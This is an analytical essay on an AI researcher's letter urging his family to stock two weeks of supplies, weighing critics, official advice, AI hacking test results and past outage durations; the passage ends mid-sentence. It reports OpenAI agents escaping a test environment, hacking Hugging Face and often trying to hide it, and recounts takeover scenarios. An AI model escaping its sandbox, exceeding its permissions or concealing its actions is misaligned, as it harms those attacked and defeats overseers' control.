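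Michael Mills, a University of Kent researcher who has studied preppers for more than a decade, distinguishes ordinary emergency readiness from prepping, which usually means preparing for disasters that last weeks or months (Walker 2026, *The internet's latest obsession*). By that definition, Jurkovic's advice is right at the boundary and Stuhlmüller's is past it. The American Red Cross's advice is more or less past it too, but few people would call the Red Cross a prepper organisation, so the number of days seems a poor guide to how unusual someone's fears are.

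### Whether officials name AI

None of the official recommendations in the table gives AI as a reason to store food or water. The British campaign comes fairly close, since its home page, *Are you emergency ready?*, describes emergencies ranging "from severe weather to cyber attacks". A cyberattack could involve AI, but the page does not mention AI.

Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, came closer to Jurkovic's advice in early December, a few days after the letter, when he suggested on BBC radio that people open a second bank account in case a cyberattack cuts them off from their money. *UK banking warning* (The News International, 2026) reported this as protection against "AI-related disruption", but the remarks quoted in *Open second bank account to protect against cyber attacks, AI minister says* (Woollacott, 2026) do not mention AI. Narayan said that British banks were among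 the best protected in the world, but that "each of us has to take a degree of responsibility". Nikhil Rathi, head of the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates British financial firms, has also raised the question of whether people have more than one account. The authority had counted more cyber incidents in October than in all but one month of the previous five years.

The link to AI therefore comes more from the minister's job and the press coverage than from his words. A second bank account is also a different precaution from Jurkovic's cash. It helps when one bank fails and the others keep working, which is probably the more common problem. If the card network or the electricity fails, shoppers need cash because neither account will work in a shop.

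Walker reports that the Pentagon wants US military bases to prepare to operate without outside support for at least 90 days, more than six times as long as Jurkovic suggests for families. This was the most demanding official plan of the autumn. It is probably very weak evidence of what officials expect, though it frightened some people into asking what the government was not telling them. Military planners prepare for a major war even when they think it unlikely. A base would have to keep working in such a war while an enemy tried to cut off its power and supplies, whereas a family only has to stay fed and safe until services return.

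Asked by an interviewer on 2 November about household supplies, President Trump said that Americans did not need to stock up because the country was strong and had "a great military". That reason has little bearing on a hurricane or a bank outage, though it might reassure someone who fears an invasion. His answer also fits poorly with Ready.gov's long-standing list, which includes several days of food and water.

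## Objections to the advice and the public response to the letter

The letter drew some press in its first two days, mostly from outside the United States, but very little public argument about the advice on food and water. The objections that apply best to that advice come from people discussing other AI warnings. Many of these objections date from September, more than two months before Jurkovic posted his warning.

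### What the press led with

Most outlets led with the odds of catastrophe, including Deccan Chronicle and Faisal on 28 November. Deccan Chronicle illustrated its story with a photograph of Vladimir Putin and the president of Kazakhstan touring an AI exhibition. RT en Español's story of 27 November, filed under "Holidays" and "End of the world", had a family's fear in the headline and the supplies just below it.

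On the same day, the Colombian station Radio Santa Fe published *Aterradora carta de especialista de IA a su familia* (2026), which repeats RT's text and AI-generated picture with two changes at the top. The station dropped RT's line about food, water and cash, so its readers read about the extinction of humanity before any advice. It also corrected RT's headline, which has Jurkovic saying that he doesn't know if they will reach the next Thanksgiving, while the sentence RT quotes further down says that he is not sure they will. The two versions therefore gave different impressions of what the letter was for. Because of the copying, the number of outlets that ran the story is also a poor guide to how many journalists had read the letter.

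Neither RT nor Faisal quotes anyone reacting to Jurkovic's warning. Faisal mentions it alongside other warnings about AI. About 400 scientists called in October for an international oversight body, and a United Nations scientific panel published a brief in September on the risk of AI getting out of human control. These scientists share Jurkovic's general worry, but nothing suggests that they would tell a family to store water.

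Few people seem to have answered the supply advice under their own names on X, LessWrong, Reddit or Substack. Zvi Mowshowitz was likely to do so, because his weekly newsletter follows most of what AI safety researchers argue about. His Thanksgiving issue, *AI #196* (Mowshowitz 2026), came too early, since he last changed it nearly two hours before Jurkovic posted. The next, *AI #197* (Mowshowitz 2026), dated 3 December, does not mention the letter in its introduction or in the first twenty items of its contents. The practical advice he does give there is to upgrade one's cryptography, after a week of news about advances in code-breaking.

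The reason for this silence is unclear. People in the field may have thought two weeks of food too ordinary to argue about, or they may have been busy. Mowshowitz, for example, writes that he is behind because too many big things are happening.

The letter also competed for attention with other commentary on AI. Around the holiday, the *New York Times* published a guide to discussing AI doom, *Wired* wrote about family arguments over AI, and the conservative site Twitchy ran mocking coverage. The Dutch historian Rutger Bregman released a video that week called "Yes, you should panic about AI".

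Some of the letter's readers had probably already been stocking up on supplies. Diaz (2026) reported for NPR on 20 November, in *Being a prepper once came with a stigma*, that the month's technology failures were sending people online to learn from preppers. The photograph with her story shows a woman buying emergency supplies at a surplus store in Los Angeles on 18 November, eight days before Jurkovic posted.

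### Coxon's warning in September

People had already spent much of September arguing about whether AI researchers should talk like this in public. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He had spent three years at Anthropic and OpenAI working on pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a model. He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could wipe out humanity this decade, and that both companies were gambling with people's lives.

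The post had more than 150 million views within two days, according to *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, Forlini's (2026) commentary for Fortune. The singer Sheryl Crow urged her Instagram followers to take Coxon seriously. Forlini thinks the timing helped, because the public had recently learned that AI agents from OpenAI had escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

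Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend), replied that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent. CBS News put the figure in its headline, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026), and Deccan Chronicle later did the same with Jurkovic's.

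Around 10 November, the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris wrote on X that there was a "maybe 20%" chance that within a year problems with AI would stop people from going about life normally. They might be dead, enslaved, or caught up in collateral damage such as a war. His estimate is very close to the top of Jurkovic's range for the end of 2027, and his description of the crisis is very close to Jurkovic's. The next day, in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, Wennerberg (2026) complained that Shlegeris had buried the threat under dry qualifiers, whereas Hubinger had announced possible extinction as if it were a fun fact. Jurkovic's letter to his family avoids both faults. It has qualifiers too, but they don't obscure what he is afraid of.

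### Who gains from the warning

One objection is that warnings of catastrophe serve the AI industry's commercial interests. Tenbarge (2026), a journalist who writes the newsletter Spitfire News, answered Coxon on 12 September in *I don't believe AI will kill us all*, calling such proclamations an established way for the industry to build "market hype" and influence regulation. The reasoning is that a product that might end the world must be very powerful, and a company that was first to describe the danger can ask to help write the rules. Tenbarge adds that Coxon had reportedly worked at Anthropic for only about six weeks, or a few months at most. Paris Marx, a left-wing critic of the technology industry, has similarly called the apocalypse a "science fictional storyline" that distracts from more ordinary harms.

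On 30 November, John Palfrey responded to Ron Lieber's article on preparing a household and to a recent warning by Alexandr Wang of Meta. He did not mention the letter, which was then four days old. Palfrey finds it puzzling that the people who warn about AI getting out of control are so often the people building it. When someone from another company repeats the warning, he suspects them of trying to show that their technology is as advanced as a rival's.

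Some executives may well warn about AI to advertise their products. That explanation fits Coxon badly, since he left and accused two employers of recklessness, which is unlikely to promote either. It doesn't fit Jurkovic much better, because he works for an organisation that sells no AI and takes no money from the companies that do.

Breitbart, a conservative American site, has raised this kind of suspicion about Jurkovic's employer, METR, describing it as aligned with Anthropic and with effective altruism. In METR's defence, it has run the same kind of pilot assessment with four of Anthropic's rivals. METR does need the companies' cooperation, but that gives it a reason to be polite about their products, since they can shut it out. This would push its staff towards milder warnings than the one Jurkovic wrote.

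Breitbart's description has more substance on policy. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had just published the second part of his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which, Mowshowitz reports, sets out what AI legislation should include. Calling for rules therefore does not by itself prove that someone is independent of Anthropic. A leading AI company might even welcome a slowdown that kept its rivals behind it. But the strict international limits Jurkovic asks for would also delay Anthropic's own next models, so it is far from obvious that the company would benefit.

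Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find how to do the most good with limited time and money. Many of its members have long considered AI one of the largest dangers, and much of the AI safety field developed around the movement. The effective altruist label might help explain why Jurkovic chose this work and which risks he notices first, but it doesn't affect whether a bank's app could stop working.

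The objection about motive is weakest against the supply advice, because AI companies don't sell more subscriptions when people store food and water. Palfrey seems to have reached much the same view in practice, since he ends his complaint about the people who warn us by reporting that his new Jackery battery pack is charging in the dining room. He also wants publicly supported limits on AI companies, with commitments from more than one country and civil and criminal liability, which is similar to what Jurkovic wants.

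Wennerberg declines to judge whether the predictions are true but presumes that safety researchers sincerely believe them. Most do seem sincere, judging by what they give up. But sincere people can be wrong about the future, so this addresses only the objection about their motives.

### How the shops would empty

Neil Steinberg, a Chicago newspaper columnist, complained in October that nobody explains how AI would empty the shops. He was writing about AI warnings in general, a month before the letter, but his complaint also applies to the supply advice, because a family can't tell whether to store food without some idea of what would stop the deliveries.

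According to the two press accounts, Jurkovic's letter mentions an AI breaking into critical infrastructure and cites companies that AI systems have reportedly helped to hack. Neither account reports him explaining how a break-in would empty shop shelves. But shops depend on computer networks and electricity, so an attacker who disables either can stop people from buying food even if the warehouses are full.

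Real events have covered parts of this chain. *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade* (Gioino, 2026) describes how a swarm of about 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face in July and in many cases tried to hide it. So AI agents can break into a company without anyone telling them to. The October cyberattack on French supermarkets showed that food retailers are vulnerable to hackers. But the July attack did no known lasting harm, and a website for sharing models is very different from a national food supply. Steinberg could fairly say that he has yet to see an AI carry out the whole chain.

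Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit that studies how to make advanced AI behave as intended. When people ask for details, he compares a superintelligent AI to the chess grandmaster Magnus Carlsen. An ordinary player can be sure of losing to Carlsen without knowing which piece will deliver checkmate.

The comparison is a reasonable defence of a forecast that humanity would lose, but it is little help in choosing supplies, because the right supplies depend on the method the AI uses. A family needs cash if its bank account is frozen, water if the water system fails, and mainly the ability to stay at home for months if an engineered virus is spreading. Someone who says the method is unpredictable therefore has no grounds for recommending particular supplies. Soares may not need to answer Steinberg's question directly, but anyone who gives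 household advice should.

### Supplies and extinction

Another objection is that supplies are pointless if everyone is going to die. Some scenarios support this objection. In one on the *AI 2027* website, which Wennerberg quotes, an AI silently infects most of humanity with biological weapons and then triggers them. Drones kill the few survivors, including preppers in bunkers.

Soares said on a podcast in October that he does not save for retirement because he thinks it more likely than not that humanity has less than a decade left. He still has a 401(k), an American retirement account, from his time at Google, but has paid nothing into it for about ten years. His remarks were about money, not food, and he made them a month before the letter.

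It might seem that Jurkovic, who gives humanity even odds of being destroyed or disempowered by the end of 2030, ought to be as indifferent to tinned food as Soares is to his pension. He needn't be. Retirement savings pay out only to someone who lives for decades in a world where money still works, whereas stored food pays out within weeks. The possibility of extinction also reduces the value of supplies less than people tend to assume. If p is the chance that everyone is dead before they are needed, then

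value of the supplies = (1 − p) × their value if people are alive

Jurkovic puts the chance of an AI crisis in 2027 at 20 per cent at most, which includes disruption and survivable takeover as well as extinction. Even if the whole 20 per cent were extinction, the supplies would keep four fifths of their expected value. If the chance of extinction were 50 per cent, they would keep half. This calculation doesn't show how useful the supplies would be to people who are still alive, which depends on the kind of breakdown.

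The same arithmetic gives Soares a reason to save less for a pension but hardly a reason to save nothing, since a chance of death somewhat above 50 per cent would only roughly halve the pension's value. He may also expect that survivors would have little use for a pension, or he may have better uses for the money now. In any case, being wrong would be worse for Soares, who could be poor in old age, than for Jurkovic, whose relatives would have some extra rice.

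Soares does not think disaster is inevitable, and says "I do everything I can to stop this eventuality". He refers to C. S. Lewis's 1948 essay *On Living in an Atomic Age*, which argues that if the bomb comes, people should be doing ordinary things such as playing tennis, not hiding from it. Gioino reports that Soares would want people to be lobbying their governments for treaties if disaster comes.

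In *Do we really need to panic about AI?*, published on 1 December, the writer Kevin Foster replies to Bregman's video, not to the letter (Foster, 2026). Bregman says that AI may kill many or all of us within five years, and ends by asking viewers to call their representatives, protest, donate and talk to people. Foster calls this a "ludicrous ending" and argues that such a passive response is insane if Armageddon really is close. He contrasts it with the German and Italian athletes who decided that words could not stop fascism and took up arms in the Spanish Civil War.

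Foster could have made the same complaint about Jurkovic, whose remedies, such as storing food, are just as ordinary. But someone who takes the mild step of calling a senator may be asking for something drastic. Soares, for example, can imagine supporting American air strikes on Canadian data centres if those centres had a real chance of producing a superintelligence. He sees this as how a nation treats a serious problem, and only governments could carry out such strikes or negotiate the treaty that would make them unnecessary. Individuals who tried to stop AI by force would probably fail and discredit everyone who shared their worry.

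Foster has a point about tone. It is jarring to read that one's family may not live another year and then be told to keep some cash in the house. These sentences probably concern different outcomes. Jurkovic's rules are meant to prevent the worst one, and the food is for something milder. The letter would be easier to follow if it separated these outcomes, but the press accounts do not suggest that it does.

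### The charge of spreading dread

The last group of critics think such warnings do harm even when they are well meant. Sharp (2026), in *Some of All Fears*, written on 18 September, accepts that anxiety about AI is rational but calls the ten days of conversation since Coxon's post "absurd and irresponsible". Andrew Sharp co-hosts a technology podcast, and a few weeks earlier a listener had scolded him, wanting him to speak up for ordinary people terrified by AI risk. Tenbarge also received many messages from anxious readers after sharing a sceptical thread about Coxon.

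In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, Gold (2026) objected on 14 September to Hubinger's figure of 10 per cent. Jake Gold, who builds computing infrastructure for AI and is not hostile to the technology, argues that a stated probability implies expertise. Most people will take a number from the head of alignment science at Anthropic for an expert estimate, but nobody has ever observed an extinction caused by AI, and no field has a record of predicting one. Gold cites the engineer Bryan Cantrill, who had written the day before that it was irresponsible of technologists to spread fear in this way.

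Jurkovic presented his figures as personal assessments, and he used a coin toss, which sounds less like a measurement than 50 per cent does. This didn't help much, because Deccan Chronicle turned the coin toss back into a percentage within two days. Anyone who publishes such a number on X can expect that, so Gold's objection still holds for the headline forecast. It is less damaging to the supply advice, because people have observed plenty of power cuts and bank failures, and a family can decide to store water without believing any number about extinction.

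Families could also get this advice with much less fear attached. *'Be prepared for everything'* (Santucci and Yancey-Bragg, 2026), published in USA Today on 21 November, five days before the letter, reported that experts see no need for bunkers or months of supplies but always recommend an emergency stash of essentials. That is close to Jurkovic's advice, but without the forecast of death that causes the dread in his letter. If the forecast is roughly right, however, leaving it out would have meant hiding from his family what he most wanted them to know. The dread objection is strongest on behalf of strangers who read the letter in the news, because they could not call him to ask what he meant, unlike the loved ones he was writing to.

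### Alarms without instructions

Fortune had published the opposite complaint from Forlini in September, that Coxon raised the alarm without saying what anyone should do, so his post was more likely to produce anxiety than change. A friend of hers, an arts and culture reporter, had asked in a group chat about "the impending AI apocalypse and what to do about it", and Forlini thought everyone should be asking this.

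She wanted him to name a project to shut down or leaders who should resign, propose a law, or publish emails or screenshots showing when the companies had ignored a danger. The technology journalist Taylor Lorenz likewise asked for specific instances of negligence, and accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear".

Jurkovic's letter does better at telling readers what to do. It asks them to press their political representatives for strict international rules and to get more people working on AI safety. The advice on supplies is the most concrete, since a family could follow it within days and know when they had finished. That may justify including it even if its practical value is small, although finishing the task can also leave people feeling safer than they are.

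The political request is vaguer, since the press accounts mention no bill, treaty text or limit on computing power that a reader could ask a representative to support. Faisal gives one useful date, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, but presents it as background, not as part of Jurkovic's plan.

The letter's evidence would probably disappoint Forlini and Lorenz almost as much as the evidence in Coxon's post did. Jurkovic cites hacking incidents that had already been in the news, and the accounts include no new documents about any company. He works outside the companies and may have no such documents to publish, an excuse Coxon did not have. The letter would give Forlini's friend a phone call to make and a few supplies to buy, but it would not name a project she could ask her representative to stop.

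## How likely a long breakdown of services is in 2027

For an AI crisis to leave a family without shops, water or payments for two weeks, an AI system must be able to break into the computers behind those services, somebody or the AI itself must use that ability to shut the services down, and the repairs must take weeks. The evidence that AI can break in is now strong. The evidence on whether it would be used to shut down services is mixed, and very little suggests that an outage caused by hacking would last for weeks.

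### Breaking in

Five days after the letter, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier AI, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The institute had asked three OpenAI models to break into Zero Energy, the hardest simulated company network it had built, without human help. Two of the three succeeded in every run they completed.

In earlier tests, the institute had left a way in for the models to find. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete one of these tests, against a small and weakly defended network. Zero Energy had no planted way in. The institute built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The work took five months,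 and the institute expected the network to stay difficult for much longer, but the models solved it the first time anyone used it.

GPT-6.2 Astra got in on all 12 attempts. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The slightly older GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it finished, at a median of 42.6 hours and $429. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, failed every time, although it might have done better with more time. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost, $100,000 would pay for about 600 attempts.

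GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, but a model that succeeds only 78 per cent of the time would still have about a 5 per cent chance of doing that (0.78^12 ≈ 0.05). A bigger limitation is that all twelve runs were against the same network. They show that the model can reliably beat Zero Energy, but they are a poor guide to how many real companies it could beat.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) has the fullest account of the other limits. Zero Energy had automated defences but no security staff watching for intruders, so the test didn't measure whether the models could stay hidden or do lasting damage. A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than the institute intended, much like an attacker who already had a foothold. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no real users, so the models had less to navigate but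 also fewer ways in. The institute tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off, and OpenAI has restricted what the public version will do.

Zero Energy imitates the office network of an invented company that does commercial research and, despite its name, has nothing to do with electricity. A water company's office network may be similar, but its pumps run on specialised equipment that the test did not include. The institute calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling", which is a fair description of the models, but a model that could do more in an office network might still struggle with the equipment in a pumping station.

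The institute also thinks the results support OpenAI's decision to give both models its highest danger rating for hacking, "Critical". A model can meet either of two conditions for that rating. The first is that it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems in the real world, without human help. The second is that it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when told only the general goal. Zero Energy, a simulated office, is good evidence for the second condition but much weaker evidence for the first, which a family storing water has more reason to care about.

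### Weaknesses in cryptography

The next day, 2 December, three US agencies made a separate worry public in a joint statement published by the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency. They announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography now in use. Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps data secret and lets computers check whom they are dealing with. It protects bank logins, and city power grids also rely on it (Paoletto, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*). The agencies did not consider the discoveries an "immediate and widespread threat".

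Eight technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, endorsed a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand future quantum computers. The NSA also told the operators of the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move, according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026).

The public still doesn't know which systems are at risk. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which sets the civilian standards, issued a statement on 3 December that named no algorithms. Soghoian (2026) writes in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that those who know the details are apparently sworn to secrecy. Geller (2026) reports in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that experts have seen no evidence that AI has cracked modern encryption, but still want businesses to upgrade quickly.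 The chief executive of Cloudflare, one of the eight companies, was less reassuring. Mowshowitz quotes him as writing that there are worse things than cracking RSA-2048, a very widely used form of encryption.

It is hard to know how reassuring the agencies' assessment is. The agencies have seen the discoveries and most of their critics haven't, but officials would also have reason to sound calm about a serious flaw, since alarm could start a bank run. A flaw in widely used cryptography could affect many banks at once, in which case a second bank account would not help. That strengthens the argument for keeping some cash but adds little to the argument for storing water, because someone would still have to use the flaw to stop the pumps.

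### Who would attack, and why

The press accounts of the letter don't name the companies that AI systems reportedly helped to hack this year. The best-known victim is Hugging Face, which OpenAI's models broke into in July. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes the break-in as inadvertent and reports that OpenAI later admitted it could have reacted sooner. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real-world systems during security tests over the summer, mostly by basic means.

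These incidents support Jurkovic's worry that an AI might attack somebody without a malicious person directing it. OpenAI's models did so before Astra was available; OpenAI reported that Astra had no part in the Hugging Face break-in. But a model that goes outside the limits of a test is very different from one that has the goal of shutting down a country's water supply.

NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) judges that AI is unlikely to change what criminals and hostile states want, but highly likely to make them faster and more efficient. Most criminal hackers want money, so they need victims who can still pay, and they want to avoid an international police hunt. This makes them less likely to cause a blackout deliberately, but they could still cause one by accident. In 2021, a gang attacked the American fuel company Colonial Pipeline with ransomware, which locks a victim's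 files so that hackers can demand payment. The gang later declared that it wanted money and had not meant to cause problems for society, but by then the company had shut down its own pipeline as a precaution and drivers were queuing for petrol.

Some states, though, have had this ability for years. American agencies warned in February 2024 that hackers working for China had got into the networks of power, water and transport organisations, apparently to be ready to disrupt them in a future conflict. The hackers are not known to have switched anything off since. A state's decision to attack such services seems to depend more on whether there is a war than on how good its hackers are. AI probably makes more difference to people who already wanted to do serious damage but didn't know how.

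GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards don't apply to open models, which anyone can download and alter. Open models trail the best closed ones by months, so one as good at hacking as Astra could well appear during 2027.

The predicted wave of cyberattacks had not arrived by 3 November, when the NCSC published its annual report. Software makers were fixing flaws in record numbers, but experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attackers exploiting them (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later, the agency described "a marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI, but said the attackers were exploiting only familiar weaknesses (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

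The NCSC also considers it "highly likely" that someone will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure by 2028. British officials normally use that phrase for a probability of about 80 to 90 per cent. NCSC's *Cyber chief* gives the period as "within two years", which runs well past the end of 2027. The forecast would also come true if a water company lost its billing records but its water supply wasn't interrupted.

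Even within the NCSC, people differ in emphasis on whether AI will help attackers or defenders more. In September Dave Chismon, one of its senior technologists, warned that defenders could not yet use AI as freely as attackers. According to the November report, defenders are likely to keep the "structural advantage", since they own the systems and can change them, provided they invest in doing so. Both could be right if defenders are behind in 2027 but win in the end. More than 100 companies suggested roughly this in August, when they warned that organisations had only months to prepare. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) mentions hospitals and water treatment plants among the likely targets. Some of the signatories sell security services, but they also run a good part of the systems at risk.

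### The French refrigerators and the November outages

The attack that most directly affected food supplies happened on the night of 11 to 12 October, when hackers took remote control of refrigeration equipment in several hundred French supermarkets and forced it to defrost. Some units reached 50 °C, and Landymore reports that some equipment caught fire. Yaktu's *Une cyberattaque fait surchauffer les frigos de centaines de supermarchés* (2026) reports that the attack hit at least 300 Intermarché and Netto shops, just under a hundred Coopérative U shops, and some E.Leclerc, Carrefour and Monoprix shops. Staff had to throw away large amounts of fresh and frozen food, and Intermarché's chief executive put its losses at "tens of millions of euros" in a single day.

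Nobody has confirmed that AI played any part in the attack, and the attackers were still unknown when Landymore wrote. Landymore thinks they probably used AI to some degree because so many programmers do, but this is a guess based on programmers in general, so the attack is weak evidence about AI.

The cyberattack on French supermarkets' refrigeration is better evidence about food shops. *Cyberattack disrupts refrigeration at hundreds of French supermarkets* (Martin, 2026) cites a report by the French broadcaster BFMTV that the competing chains had all bought controllers from the same Danish manufacturer, Danfoss, and that the attackers targeted older versions of its software. A shopper who found the freezers empty at Intermarché might have found the same at Carrefour. Still, the overnight attack was costly for the chains but did not cause a national shortage. France has many thousands of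 supermarkets, and the attack did not affect the tins, rice and bottled water on their shelves.

A month later, a run of outages between 11 and 17 November looked to many people like the start of something worse. Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the NSA had failures, and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration caused the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. The Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (November 2026) that the government and the companies had found no evidence of a cyberattack or of any link between the failures. Microsoft also ruled out AI as the cause of its own outage.

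AI may still have contributed indirectly. Organisations are hurrying to fix flaws that AI has found, and a hurried fix can break something else. The US director of national intelligence blamed the NSA's outage on this kind of repair. Richard Horne, who runs the NCSC, says that large technology companies now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that programmers fixed more than a thousand in one month in Linux, the operating system on many of the world's servers. The rush to replace cryptography will add to this work. Some of the disruption in 2027 could therefore come from largely reasonable defensive work.

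### How long past failures lasted

The table lists nine large failures of the past eleven years or so, from the shortest to the longest.

| Failure | Cause | What stopped | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western Ukraine, December 2015 | Cyberattack | Power for about 230,000 customers | 1 to 6 hours |
| Spain and Portugal, April 2025 | Voltage surge that spread across the grid | Power in almost all of both mainlands | 12 to 16 hours for the main grid |
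| Rogers, Canada, July 2022 | Mistake in a network upgrade | Phones and internet for over 12 million people; debit payments nationwide | About a day |
| Colonial Pipeline, US, May 2021 | Ransomware | A large share of the East Coast's fuel | 5 days to restart |
| Venezuela, March 2019 | Fault on a badly maintained grid | Power in most of the country | Up to a week |
| Kyivstar, Ukraine, December 2023 | Cyberattack | Mobile service for about 24 million people | 8 days |
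| CrowdStrike, worldwide, July 2024 | Faulty security update | About 8.5 million Windows computers, many at airlines, banks and hospitals | A few days for most; 10 days for 99 per cent |
| Asheville, North Carolina, September 2024 | Hurricane Helene | Safe tap water | 53 days |
| Puerto Rico, September 2017 | Hurricane Maria | Power across the whole island | About 11 months for the last customers |

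Only two of the nine lasted two weeks, and hurricanes caused both. Hurricane Maria brought down most of Puerto Rico's power lines, many of them in the mountains. The island's power company was bankrupt, and poles, cable and crews had to come from the mainland by sea or air. In Asheville, floods washed away water mains and filled the main reservoir with mud that the treatment plant could not remove. In both places, crews had to rebuild power lines or water mains before service could return.

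The other seven left most of the equipment intact. In 2015, Ukrainian engineers drove to their substations and switched the power back on by hand. Spain and Portugal could restart their grids area by area because the lines and power stations still worked. CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty update after 78 minutes, and most of the delay after that occurred because technicians had to repair computers one at a time. Among the places without a storm, Venezuela took longest to restore power because its neglected grid kept collapsing when engineers tried to restart it.

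Companies can take much longer than this to recover from hackers. The British retailer Marks & Spencer stopped taking online orders for 46 days after a cyberattack in 2025. But its shops and its competitors stayed open, so its customers could still buy food. Households can often get through a long failure at one company because they can turn to others. The French attack is worrying because it reached at least five competing retail groups overnight.

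The list is small, and I chose famous cases, not a random sample. More importantly, none of the attackers kept coming back. An intruder that broke in again after every repair could keep a service down for weeks without destroying anything, and the NCSC says AI is already improving attackers' persistence. The other way to make a failure last would be to ruin equipment remotely, as the French attackers did on a small scale with refrigerators. Losing large power transformers would be far worse, because they are built to order and a replacement can take more than a year. A two-week failure caused by AI would probably require either repeated break-ins or remote destruction of equipment, and neither has happened to a whole country's services outside a war.

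### Forecasts of other things

Few public forecasters have tried to estimate the chance of weeks without services. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November, Paul Christiano warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", as Forbes Australia (November 2026) reported in *'Sock puppets'*. His view deserves weight because he has thought about the subject for a long time. But his three years run to late 2029, and a takeover need not involve a blackout, so readers can't infer the odds of a long breakdown in 2027 from his warning.

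In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters, who have unusually good records of prediction, when AI would outperform all but the best tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming that this happens during the century. The median answer was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. These dates make Jurkovic's look very early. They are less reassuring about hacking, since an AI might be able to break into a power company's systems before it could outperform most professionals in every other field. The panel also answered in April and May, before the Astra models existed. The AI Security Institute has had to raise its own forecasts of hacking ability several times this year.

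Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan have a different reason to expect slower effects. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they accept that AI will keep improving quickly but argue that people and organisations will determine how fast it changes the world. A hospital, for example, has to retrain its staff, rewrite its procedures and satisfy its regulator before it can hand work to AI.

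I find this argument persuasive about jobs and about leaders handing over decisions, but less so about cyberattacks, because criminal gangs don't have to satisfy regulators. Slow organisations also leave known security flaws unfixed for months, so the slowness that delays the benefits of AI could make the attacks worse. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan seem aware of this, since they call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks.

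The forecast closest to the household's question is Jurkovic's own 5 per cent chance of a day-long grid failure affecting more than 10 million people by July 2027. Ordinary causes may account for all of that risk. Venezuela's 2019 blackout would have met his conditions, and the 2003 blackout in the north-eastern United States and Ontario probably would have too. Even one such blackout a decade would mean a chance of about 5 per cent in any half-year.

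### A rough estimate

The three steps can be put together as a product:

chance of a long breakdown = chance that AI is able × chance of a serious attack if it is × chance that the failure then lasts two weeks

Suppose that AI is certainly able, and that there is an even chance of a serious AI-assisted attack on some rich country's power, water or payments in 2027. The second figure is only a guess, and probably a high one. If one such attack in ten caused a two-week failure, the total would be 5 per cent, the bottom of Jurkovic's range for a ruined holiday season. To reach the top of his range, 20 per cent, two attacks in five would have to last that long. (His range also includes takeover, so he need not believe either figure.)

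The seven failures without storm damage give a rough check on this, although only three of them were cyberattacks. All seven ended within two weeks. If one such failure in ten lasted longer, the chance of all seven ending that soon would be 0.9^7, or about 48 per cent. If two in five did, the chance would be 0.6^7, or about 3 per cent. So past failures fit the bottom of the range well enough but not the top, though the top could still be right if damage from AI attacks turns out to be much harder to repair than anything so far.

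My guess is lower than either. I think there is a 1 or 2 per cent chance that AI will be a main cause of a two-week failure of power, water or payments across a large part of a rich country in 2027. That guess could easily be wrong by a factor of three. The chance for any one family is smaller, because such a failure would probably affect one country and perhaps only one service. On much of the Gulf Coast, a hurricane is more likely than AI to cause two weeks without power.

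## What two weeks of supplies would and would not do

A long breakdown of services in 2027 looks unlikely, but a cheap precaution that works can still be worth taking. Two weeks of food and water would help a lot in some of the emergencies Jurkovic fears and very little in others. Food, water and some cash would do little about cold or interrupted medical care, which mattered more than hunger in two of the worst recent American power failures.

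### Water and food for four people

At the American standard of one US gallon of water per person per day, four people need

4 people × 14 days × 1 gallon = 56 gallons ≈ 212 litres

That much water weighs 212 kilograms and fills eight seven-gallon containers. The containers cost roughly $160 in total, and the tap water costs almost nothing. American health officials advise replacing the water every six months. Many American homes also have a water heater with a 40- or 50-gallon tank, which holds most of the two weeks' water for a family that knows how to shut it off and drain it.

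A gallon of water per person per day is enough for drinking, cooking and a quick wash, but a single toilet flush can use more than that.

For food, 2,000 kilocalories each per day comes to

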